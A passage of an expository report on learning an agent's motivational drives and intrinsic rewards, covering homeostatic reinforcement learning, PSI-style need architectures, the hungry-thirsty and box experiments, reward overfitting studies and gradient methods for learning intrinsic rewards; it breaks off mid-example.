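# Learning an agent's drives from data instead of writing them by hand

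## What motivational variables are and which parts of them can be learned

A motivational variable is an internal quantity of an agent that affects what the agent pursues, as distinct from what it believes or how it acts. For example, a hungry animal and a sated one may know equally well where the food is, but only the hungry one will walk over to it. Since the late 1990s, researchers have built such quantities into robots and simulated creatures, under names such as energy, pain, restlessness, curiosity and competence. In most of these systems, a person wrote down which quantities exist, how fast each one grows, what relieves it and how much weight it gets relative to the others.

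An agent's drives do not have to be written by hand. Gradient descent can tune the numbers in their formulas, a search over short programs can generate whole formulas, an observer can infer the drives from behaviour, and selection can keep the variants that do well. Understanding what these methods learn requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and the older psychology of drives.

### Agents, policies and rewards

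In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it observes its current state and picks an action using a rule called its policy. It then receives a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time large. The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy.

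Nothing in this scheme settles where the reward comes from. In the standard theory the designer decides it in advance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. For a board game that is no hardship, since winning is the point. For an animal, or a robot that has to look after itself for a year, the right number is much less obvious. In an animal the reward must also arise inside the body, from the activity of nerves. Reward that an agent computes internally, as opposed to reward for the designer's task, goes by the name of intrinsic reward. (Some writers use the term more narrowly. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reserve it for signals like curiosity, which depend on no particular resource, and class hunger as extrinsic.)

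### From Hull's drives to homeostatic reward

Experimental psychologists had a theory of where reward comes from well before reinforcement learning existed. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, a revision of the theory in his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*, the Yale psychologist Clark Hull proposed that reinforcement occurs when a response to a stimulus coincides with a drop in the nerve signal characteristic of a need. The stimulus then becomes more likely to evoke that response. Hull's equation for the strength of a learned response also multiplies habit by drive, so an animal with a well-practised habit but no drive does nothing. In his account, the drive for food rises roughly in a straight line for the first three hours without food, peaks at about 59 hours, and falls to the threshold of responding by about 100 hours, as starvation weakens the animal.

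In this report, a need is a motivational variable that records how far some condition is from its set point. The set point is the level, or range of levels, that the agent's design calls for and at which the need counts as satisfied. A drive is the pressure to act that the agent computes from one or more needs.

Hull's theory had difficulty explaining anticipation. Animals eat before any deficit appears and respond to challenges in advance, but the theory gives an animal at its set point no reason to act, because it has no drive to reduce. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) count this difficulty among the drawbacks that limited the theory's use.

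Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, dealt with the problem by handing the drive to a reinforcement learner. They describe the body as a point H with one coordinate h_i for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature, and the set point as another point, H*. The drive is a distance between the two:

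D(H) = ( Σ |h_i* − h_i|^n )^(1/m)

The reward for an event that shifts the body by K is the amount by which the distance shrinks:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Homeostatic reward equals the reduction in a drive. Food gives a hungry agent a positive reward because it moves the agent closer to the set point H*. If the agent is already at or beyond H*, the same food moves it further away, and the reward is negative.

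Their central result is that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. Since every reward is a difference, the discrete version takes one line of algebra:

Σ γ^t (D_t − D_{t+1}) = D_0 − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D_{t+1}

The starting drive D_0 is given, so the policy that maximizes the left side also minimizes the discounted sum of future drives. This result requires discounting, because with γ = 1 the left side reduces to the first drive minus the last. A policy that passes through near-starvation would then score as well as one that goes straight to the set point, if both end in the same state.

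An agent can learn to respond before its internal state changes. In an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, a cue preceded daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, temperature rose above normal. Their simulated agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or do nothing. It learned to warm itself before the ethanol took effect because this reduced the total deviation from its normal temperature.

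When the exponents satisfy n > m > 1 and the body is below its set point, a larger portion gives more reward, a given portion gives more reward to a more deprived agent, a strong unrelated need reduces the reward, and the agent avoids gambles. Researchers observe all four effects in animals, and a designer who changes the exponents can lose some of them.

### One step of a single need

A simplified version with one need can be written in three lines. Let h be the size of the need, from 0 (satisfied, the set point) to 1. Let g be the amount the need grows per step, s the amount by which a certain event reduces it, and e a variable that is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

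h' = clip(h + g − s·e, 0, 1)

V(h) = w·h²

reward = V(h) − V(h')

The clip function limits values to the range from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of the need. V stands for the drive here, although textbooks often use the same letter for the value function.

With w = 1, h = 0.5, g = 0.01 and s = 0.4, the relieving event lowers h to 0.5 + 0.01 − 0.4 = 0.11. The drive falls from 0.25 to 0.0121, and the agent receives a reward of 0.238. Without the event, h rises to 0.51, the drive rises to 0.2601, and the agent receives a reward of −0.010.

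The same event produces very different rewards at different times. At h = 1, it lowers the need to 0.61 and gives a reward of 0.628. At h = 0.1, it lowers the need to 0 and gives a reward of 0.01, and at h = 0 it gives no reward. An agent under this reward therefore has a reason to stop and turn to something else. This is a large part of the appeal for designers, and Moerland and colleagues note that the approach gives an agent a natural way to switch between goals.

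Clipping h has side effects that the full theory lacks. The agent gets no penalty for overshooting, because h cannot go below 0, and once h reaches 1 it gets no further penalty for neglecting the need. The reward also depends only on h going down, whatever the cause, even if the variable was simply reset.

Without the growth term g, the agent could stop acting once it reached the set point. Laurencon and colleagues observe that this is true of Keramati and Gutkin's original model, where the internal state doesn't change while the agent does nothing. In Laurencon and colleagues' version, the internal state drifts continuously, so the agent has to keep acting to stay near the set point.

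Many intrinsic rewards are not homeostatic. A typical novelty bonus rewards the agent for visiting states unlike those it has seen before. It has no set point and does not subtract the previous level. Moerland and colleagues suggest that designers leave out the subtraction because they assume that such signals do not satiate. Whether curiosity should have a set point is a design decision, and a learning process could make a different choice than the designer.

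### A full system written by hand

A working agent must have several needs and some way for them to influence its behaviour. The chat-agent architecture proposed in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) shows how much a designer has to specify.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed PSI, a theory of how cognition, motivation and emotion interact. *PSI* (2013) presents it as a computational architecture with five basic human needs. Joscha Bach turned the theory into a program, MicroPsi. *MicroPsi* (Bach, 2015) includes two cognitive urges, competence and the reduction of uncertainty, alongside the physiological ones. OpenPsi later formalised part of Dörner's theory, with some technical ideas from MicroPsi. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues used it to control a virtual robot in a game.

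Mikeda and Goertzel keep the machinery and replace the body. Their need vector has entries for competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence, and leaves room for more. Each entry has a target band, and the agent tries to stay within the bands. It does not try to nurture as much as possible. The pressure from need i, which they call its urge, is

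u_i(t) = ω_i · φ_i(t_i − n_i(t))

where ω_i is an importance weight, t_i the target, and φ_i a curve, for instance an S-shaped one, under which small gaps hardly press and large ones press hard. The paper calls n_i a deficit, but the equation only works if n_i is the current level of satisfaction. If n_i were already the deficit, a bigger deficit would produce a smaller urge.

Needs and urges then set six modulators, which configure the agent's style of thinking:

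M_{t+1} = μ(N_t, u_t, S_t, U_t)

Here N_t is the need vector, u_t the vector of urges, S_t the agent's model of itself, U_t its model of the user, and μ a set of summary functions, one for each modulator.

| Modulator | What it adjusts | What it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasant or unpleasant tone | Balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Sum of the active urges |
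| Dominance | Approach or avoidance | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail against speed | Overall urge minus urgency |
| Focus | Persistence of current goals, and confidence needed before asserting something | Strength and urgency of the leading goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to reflection | Ratio of needs that the outside world can meet to needs that the agent can meet internally |

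Needs determine what the agent pursues, while modulators determine how it pursues it. Modulators are therefore not motivational variables by the definition at the start, though dominance is a borderline case because a tendency to approach or avoid partly determines the agent's goal.

Mikeda and Goertzel describe a session in which a meditation student arrives in distress. The agent's pressures for nurturing, affinity and competence rise, while its pressure for legitimacy does not change. Its arousal, resolution and attention to the student also rise. The agent lists possible acts, including mirroring, empathising, guiding the breath and staying silent, and chooses to empathise and then guide the breath. If the student responds well, the agent strengthens the link between that act and that kind of situation. A research assistant that uses the same mechanisms, but gives more weight to uncertainty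 reduction, responds to a vague request for a literature summary by asking a clarifying question.

All of this happens on paper. Mikeda and Goertzel call their work an architectural synthesis and say outright that it is not a complete implemented system, and they report no experiment. The hardest component is also the least specified. A robot can measure its battery, but a program that must read off a conversation how well it is meeting a need for affinity has no such gauge, and the paper leaves that estimate to a swappable module. (The architecture also has a governor to limit abrupt changes of state, which is a matter of constraint.)

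### The parts that learning could supply

The agent in this design learns habits, confidence estimates and the links between acts and situations, but no rule updates the weights ω, the curves φ or the targets. The companion and the research assistant have different need weights because their designers set them differently. MicroPsi is similar. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014) complained in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* that its physiological, cognitive and social needs are all hard-wired.

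MicroPsi does supply a handy inventory of the numbers involved. For each demand, *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* lists a target value, a weight, a gain from a good event, a loss from a bad one, and a decay rate at which the deviation grows on its own. With the structure around those numbers added, the candidates for learning are these:

- Which needs exist. A designer may pick seven where three would do, or miss a useful one that has no name in human psychology. Moerland and colleagues describe work by Sequeira and co-workers, who in 2011 optimised the weights on a fixed set of internal signals and by 2014 were using genetic programming, which breeds formulas, to find the signals themselves.
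- Which events feed each need, and by how much (e and s in the small example). Animals have to solve this too, because the reward for eating arrives before digestion. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell provide an estimate of the coming relief. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, and did not learn to peck one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Saccharin is the error in the other direction: it tastes like relief and brings none. If the estimate is biased, the proof that reward and stability coincide no longer holds.
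- Weights, growth rates and set points (w, g and the zero of h). Konidaris and Barto gave their agent priorities that it could adjust as it went, so that a need with a scarce remedy became pressing earlier. Laurencon and colleagues left such priorities out, on the ground that a good policy will learn about scarcity anyway. Set points can move as well, and Keramati and Gutkin regard theirs, along with the exponents m and n, as free parameters of evolution.
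- How the needs combine. If the total drive is a plain sum of terms w·h², the reward for water is the same however hungry the agent is. Take a root of the sum, as Keramati and Gutkin do, and hunger lowers the reward for everything except food. A more radical option is to let each need train its own sub-agent and have the sub-agents compete over the next action. Yoshida and colleagues cite work by Dulberg and co-workers in which this arrangement coped better with complex environments.
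- How the drive acts on behaviour. It can enter as reward, or as an input that the policy sees, or through modulators like those in the table. Some systems show the policy every need, and others only the dominant one.

The learnable parts differ greatly in how much they can change an agent's behavior. Changing the value of w makes the agent eat earlier or later, whereas adding a need, or a new event that satisfies one, can make it pursue something it had never pursued.

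### Hard cases

A thermostat has a need in a minimal sense, because it has a set point, a deviation from it and a response that shrinks the deviation. Changing the set point changes the temperature it maintains. But it has no competing needs, and it doesn't learn by using the fall in deviation as reward. It is best treated as the limiting case, with one need and one fixed reflex. Keramati and Gutkin similarly criticize the old feedback models of hunger, which produce a corrective command like "go eat" but don't explain how an animal turns it into a strategy for an uncertain world.

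A robot's battery reading can be part of a need or a belief, depending on how the robot uses it. Moerland and colleagues compare a robot's energy level to blood sugar, and if the energy shortfall enters the robot's reward, the reading is part of a need. If a delivery robot uses the reading only to work out whether it can finish its round, and recharges when it can't, the reading is a belief that serves the delivery goal. One way to tell the cases apart is to remove the deliveries and see whether the robot still goes to the charger.

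The value function is internal and steers behaviour, but it belongs with beliefs because it is a forecast. It estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and when the reward changes, further learning corrects the estimate. Until the estimate is corrected, the agent may keep pursuing what used to be rewarded, and someone who only watches the agent cannot tell an outdated forecast from a drive.

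A desire can also exist only as text, as when a developer tells a language model in its prompt that it is lonely and wants company. Mikeda and Goertzel object that the desires of D2A, an agent that simulates everyday human activities, are prompted by text, with no persistent need deficit underneath. They require an explicit variable that persists, constrains which action the agent selects, and changes with outcomes. A sentence in a prompt does not meet this requirement by itself, because it affects the model only as an instruction, and no quantity rises with neglect or falls with relief. If a program outside the model keeps a loneliness score, updates it after every conversation and writes the current level into the prompt, the score is a motivational variable, and the sentence is only the means by which it affects behaviour.

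### Learning a drive, a policy or a preference

An agent that learns the way to the kitchen has learned a policy. The same things are rewarding as before, and the agent has become better at getting them. Learning a drive changes what is rewarding. For example, w might go from 1 to 3, or a compliment might start to relieve a need that only food relieved before. An agent that lost its policy but kept its drive should return to much the same pursuits, given enough experience. The two kinds of learning usually run together in nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns under a fixed drive. In the slower outer loop, some process changes the drive and evaluates how well the agent does by a measure called the outer goal.

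Hull's idea of a learned drive shows how easily learning a drive can be confused with learning a value function. He held that a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the onset and abrupt end of a drive becomes able to arouse a drive itself. In reinforcement learning, the value function accounts for much of this. For example, an agent can learn to run to a bell that signals food without any change to its reward formula.

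Learning what humans prefer is different from learning a drive. A model that predicts which of two answers a person will like describes that person, and it shapes what an agent pursues only once someone connects its output to the agent's reward. Even then, developers judge the model by whether its predictions match people's judgements, whereas they judge a learned drive by whether an agent that learns under it ends up doing well by the outer goal. A drive can meet that standard without resembling anything a human prefers.

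## Why the most useful drive can differ from the goal it serves

A learned drive need not resemble the outer goal either, even when the search scores every candidate by that goal alone. A clear example is the hungry-thirsty domain, a small simulated world that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009).

### The hungry-thirsty domain

The world is a 6 × 6 grid. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. The simulation picks the two corners at random and keeps them fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step, and a thirsty agent cannot eat. The outer goal is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking doesn't count towards it.

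The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates of the discounted future reward for each state and action, and corrects the estimate after each step. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one.

Singh and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which leaves four numbers to choose. They tried 3,240 combinations, and this one scored highest:

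| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on the outer goal alone would have the same numbers in both columns. The agent is hungry most of the time, so the 0.04 difference in the top row is the one that matters, and it acts as a small penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best goal-based reward had such a penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Under some of the other rewards, the agent spent so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too little.

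Thirst is a motivational variable here, and a search rather than a designer set its weight. (The reward is not homeostatic, because it depends on the agent's present condition and not on the fall in a drive.)

### A search around a learner

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out the framework behind such searches in more detail. The best reward for an agent is

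r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{M ∼ P} E_{τ ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [ F(τ) ]

- A is the agent with everything settled except its reward: its learning algorithm, what it can observe, how long it lives.
- R is the set of candidate rewards, r is one of them, and A(r) is the agent learning under r.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment drawn from it.
- τ is the full record of one lifetime. ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of such records when A(r) lives in M, since chance makes each life different.
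- F is the outer goal, which gives each lifetime a score. Singh and colleagues call it fitness, because its counterpart in nature is reproductive success.
- Each E takes an average, first over lifetimes and then over environments, and argmax picks the reward with the highest average.

A(r) contains a second optimisation, the inner loop, in which the agent learns to increase the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ^t r_t. F does not appear in this sum. The only link between the two loops is the record τ of what the agent did.

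To score a candidate reward, the experimenters drew an environment, reset the agent's estimates, ran a whole life and computed F, then averaged F over many lives. They repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average, so that no reward scored worse just because the settings suited another. This is slow, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) developed a gradient method for the same problem.

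R always includes the goal-based reward, which translates F into reward, so by definition r* can never score lower than that reward. Whether r* scores higher, and by how much, depends on the agent and its world.

Singh and colleagues also expected the two loops to learn different facts. The outer loop would store facts that hold in every environment, such as the need to drink before eating, in the reward. The inner loop would store facts specific to the current environment, such as which corner has the water, in the value function.

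### Rewards for opening boxes

The 2010 paper reports two experiments. In one, two boxes stand in two corners of the same 6 × 6 grid. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent's score on the outer goal is the number of meals it eats.

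The researchers tried 54,000 candidate rewards, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. Others lived for 20,000 steps, with the boxes empty for the first 10,000.

| Agent | The two boxes | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best goal-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best goal-based |
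|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | Both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | One open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One open, one half open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

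Both of the best rewards give a hungry agent the most reward when a box is half open, although opening a box does not add to the count of meals. When food came late, an agent with one of these rewards spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and learning the way between them. It ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. The agent with the goal-based reward still had to discover by then that opening boxes leads to food.

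The two agents also ate differently. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter, so it is better to go back and forth. The agent with the best reward did this, while the one with the goal-based reward mostly waited beside a single box. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents scored worse because they didn't stop to eat.

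Two rewards that are equivalent for a perfect learner can produce very different results in a real one. In the goal-based columns, a small negative reward for each hungry step worked much better than zero, even though adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. Singh and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The agent's estimates start near zero, so when each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't.

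### Rewards for going somewhere else

The other experiment used a 3 × 3 grid in which each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square.

This agent plans. It counts what has followed each action in each state, builds a model of the world from the counts, and computes the best policy under that model at every step. But it treats its current observation as the whole state of the world, so it can't take into account which corridors it has already checked. Its reward has two terms:

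r = β_F · φ_F + β_c · φ_c, with φ_c = 1 − 1/c

Here φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. φ_c is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.98 for one it last took 50 steps ago. The search had to find the weights β_F and β_c.

| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
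| Goal-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, but the next worm always appears somewhere else, so the agent got stuck. The best agent's model made the same false prediction, but its reward, which put most of the weight on a term unrelated to worms, kept it moving through the corridors.

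The researchers had already worked out that systematic exploration would be useful in this world, so they helped the search by including the recency term among the candidates. The search found the term's weight and sign.

### The argument from limits

The general argument can be put in three premises:

1. Real agents have limits. They run out of time before they finish learning, they lack memory, or they can't plan far enough ahead. A limited agent that learns directly from the outer goal will often fall short of the best possible behaviour.
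2. For a limited agent, the reward does more than define which behaviour is best. It also affects what the agent tries and how soon it gets feedback, so the right reward can make up for a limit.
3. The designer should judge a reward by how well the agent does on the outer goal, and not by whether the reward looks like that goal.

It follows that the best reward for a limited agent need not equal the outer goal.

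The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is only that a reward can help. There may be limits that no reward in R can make up for. The third premise does not cover what the agent comes to pursue after learning under such a reward, which matters if somebody later puts the agent in a different world.

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto give the well-known advice that designers should use the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues think this is still good advice for rewards written by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the real goal. In their experiments, though, an extensive search found rewards that scored better because they contained knowledge about how to achieve the goal.

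In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described shaping rewards, which a designer can add to an existing reward to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. Eric Wiewiora later showed that adding them is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience eventually overwrites. Shaping rewards therefore can't replace a change of goal for an agent that can't remember which corridors it has searched, because that agent needs a reason to keep exploring for as long as it lives.

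Homeostatic reward is close to a shaping reward. In the notation of the one-need example, a shaping reward can take the form V(h) − γV(h'), and homeostatic reward equals that minus (1 − γ)V(h'). If a designer adds homeostatic reward to a task reward, and the agent can observe h, only the (1 − γ)V(h') term can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, this term is a penalty of one hundredth of the current drive per step. A homeostatic drive may therefore have a large effect on early learning but a much smaller one on the agent's final behavior, unless its weight w is large.

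### What happens when the limits go away

If an agent's limits are the reason a separate reward helps, removing those limits should remove the benefit, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In the extreme case, this is true almost by definition. A designer who can choose any mapping from past experience to actions can choose the best one directly, so a separate reward can't improve on it.

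Sorg and colleagues' cleanest test varies how far ahead the agent plans. The agent is again in the three-corridor world, but now it can see the worm. From the worst starting point, a plan must be eight steps long to reach the worm. They searched for the best weights on eating and recency separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9.

At depth 0, the agent does no planning and moves at random whatever its reward, so searching for a better reward didn't help. At depth 8 and above, the goal-based reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the reward found by the search helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits, with agents of intermediate ability benefiting most.

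When the worm was hidden again, the agent with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two thirds as many as the 0.1153 eaten by an agent that could remember which corridors it had checked. The reward is therefore a substitute for a better agent, but not always a good one. A better agent may need more resources, though. In another test, where an agent has to swing up a two-link arm called the acrobot, optimising the reward often improved performance more than refining the agent's representation of the state.

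In the remaining two experiments, the agent's model of the world is wrong in one place. In the first, a dark room covers two squares that the agent can't tell apart, and with the goal-based reward the agent keeps going in and coming out on the same side. In the second, a fan blows the agent away from the food, and the agent keeps trying to push through. The search produced a reward with a large negative weight for places where the agent's predictions had been failing and a small bonus for novelty, and the agent then took the long way around.

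| Reward | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, fan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Reference optimum | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the world it was not made for, and so did a version with rounded weights. The result is encouraging, but Sorg and colleagues call it small and preliminary, and the agent was the same in both worlds.

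### Evolving reward programs

These searches tuned a few numbers in a form that a person had chosen. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the hungry-thirsty domain and searched over whole programs. He used genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores them, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. His system, PushGP, uses programs whose instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and leave their results there. In principle, it can search over all computable functions.

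Each program computed a reward from its input variables. Its score was the fitness of agents that learned from that reward, across different placements of food and water. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best evolved program beat the best of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 rewards. Niekum attributes this to the fact that evolution could use any numbers, while the earlier search was limited to a coarse list.

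He then added the agent's two coordinates as inputs. Progress was slower than without them until about the tenth generation, after which the programs did slightly better. Adding two or four variables that contained only random integers slowed the search relatively little, which suggests that the search soon produced programs that ignored them. The paper reports these results as curves and doesn't print any of the winning programs, so it doesn't show whether they penalise thirst or do something else.

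Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, say such a search might be especially useful for problems that involve distributions of environments, environments that change over time, or short lifetimes. William Langdon, who compiles a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the programs in this study used only floating-point numbers and that the agent received their output in addition to its usual reward. In his reading, the gain was slight in a static world and larger when the world changed or the agents were short-lived. We would expect this from the argument from limits, since in those cases the agent has too little time to learn from the outer goal.

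### A reward that suits one learner can fail another

The main difficulty with all of these searches is that the equation defines r* for a particular agent A, so r* may not work well for an agent with a different learning algorithm, or even a different learning rate.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tests how serious reward overfitting is. It defines a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to some contexts if it does better than another reward r₂ in those contexts but worse over the whole range of contexts that matter.

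The researchers used a version of the hungry-thirsty domain with episodes of 200 steps. For each of 5,196 rewards, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes, then repeated the training with other settings. They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards. If good rewards are good for every learner, the rankings of rewards should agree across learners. Kendall's τ measures this agreement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

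| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

The rankings barely agree. One reward was 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, the agents' average score was between 5,000 and 20,000 (out of a possible 400,000) with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

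These correlations probably overstate the problem a little. Booth and colleagues removed only the rewards that were trivially wrong, so the 5,196 may include many poor ones. With ten runs each, chance will also change the order of rewards that perform about equally. But the top of the ranking was unstable too. When they compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, the first did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

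In one exception, the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C was the outer goal itself, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. So for some learners on some tasks, the most useful reward is the same as the goal.

### People overfit too

Writing rewards by hand usually involves a search too. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

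To see how well this works, researchers gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to solve the hungry-thirsty problem. More than half were PhD students. They chose the four reward numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. Each participant received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled, so the remaining 18 got a smaller 4 × 4 grid.

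The outer goal itself would have worked as a reward with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added something to it. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. With such a reward, even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing for at least one placement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

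The usual cause, seen in 83% of participants, was ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match, without adding up the reward an agent would collect over time. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water gets about 0.3 per step, while one that goes to eat gets −1 for every step of the way back on which it is both hungry and thirsty.

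Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy placements. They retrained agents on all these participants' rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned reward far outperformed the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the abandoned reward scored 138,092 with DDQN and the submitted one scored 1,031.

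That 68% is weaker evidence than the computer experiments. Booth and colleagues' definition of overfitting requires the final reward to be better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, but they did not check whether it was. Some participants may simply have made a bad choice. They also acknowledge that the whole study uses a single small domain.

They recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first definition allows fair comparison between learners, and the second can change whenever the learner does. For automated methods, they suggest searching for the reward and the other settings together, because a reward chosen beforehand may be wrong for the learner the search produces.

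## Learning a drive by gradient or by program search

A gradient method adjusts the reward while the agent is still learning from it, so it does not need to train new agents for every candidate reward. Program search tries candidates one after another, but it produces code that a person can read rather than the neural network weights that a gradient method produces.

### Differentiating through a policy update

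The gradient method that Sorg and colleagues introduced in 2010 worked only for agents that plan ahead, and it learned only the reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that also learn their policy.

The agent's policy network, with weights θ, gives the probability π_θ(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A second network, with weights η, gives an intrinsic reward r_in(s, a) between −1 and 1. The environment supplies the task reward, r_ex. In each round, the agent acts for a while under its current policy and then makes two updates.

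The first is an ordinary policy-gradient step, with the intrinsic reward added in:

θ' = θ + α · G_ex+in · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here α is a step size, and G_ex+in is the discounted sum of r_ex + λ·r_in from step t onward, where λ weights the intrinsic reward. The last term is the direction in which θ must move to make action a_t more likely. The agent therefore becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

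The second update changes the intrinsic reward:

η' = η + β · ∇_η J_ex

J_ex is the expected return from the task reward alone, which is the outer goal here, and β is another step size. Since η affects J_ex only by changing the policy, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ' J_ex · ∇_η θ'

The first factor measures how the task return depends on the new policy:

∇_θ' J_ex ≈ G_ex · ∇_θ' π_θ'(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t)

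G_ex is the discounted sum of task rewards from step t. Dividing by the old probability corrects for the old policy having chosen the actions, so the agent doesn't have to play a second episode with the new policy.

The second factor measures how the new policy depends on the intrinsic reward. It comes from differentiating the first update, in which only r_in depends on η:

∇_η θ' = α · λ · Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_in(s_i, a_i) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

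To see the direction of the change, suppose an agent chooses once per episode between actions A and B, and only A earns a task reward of 1. The policy takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so both actions are initially equally likely. Let η be the intrinsic reward for A, starting at 0, and set α, β and λ to 1.

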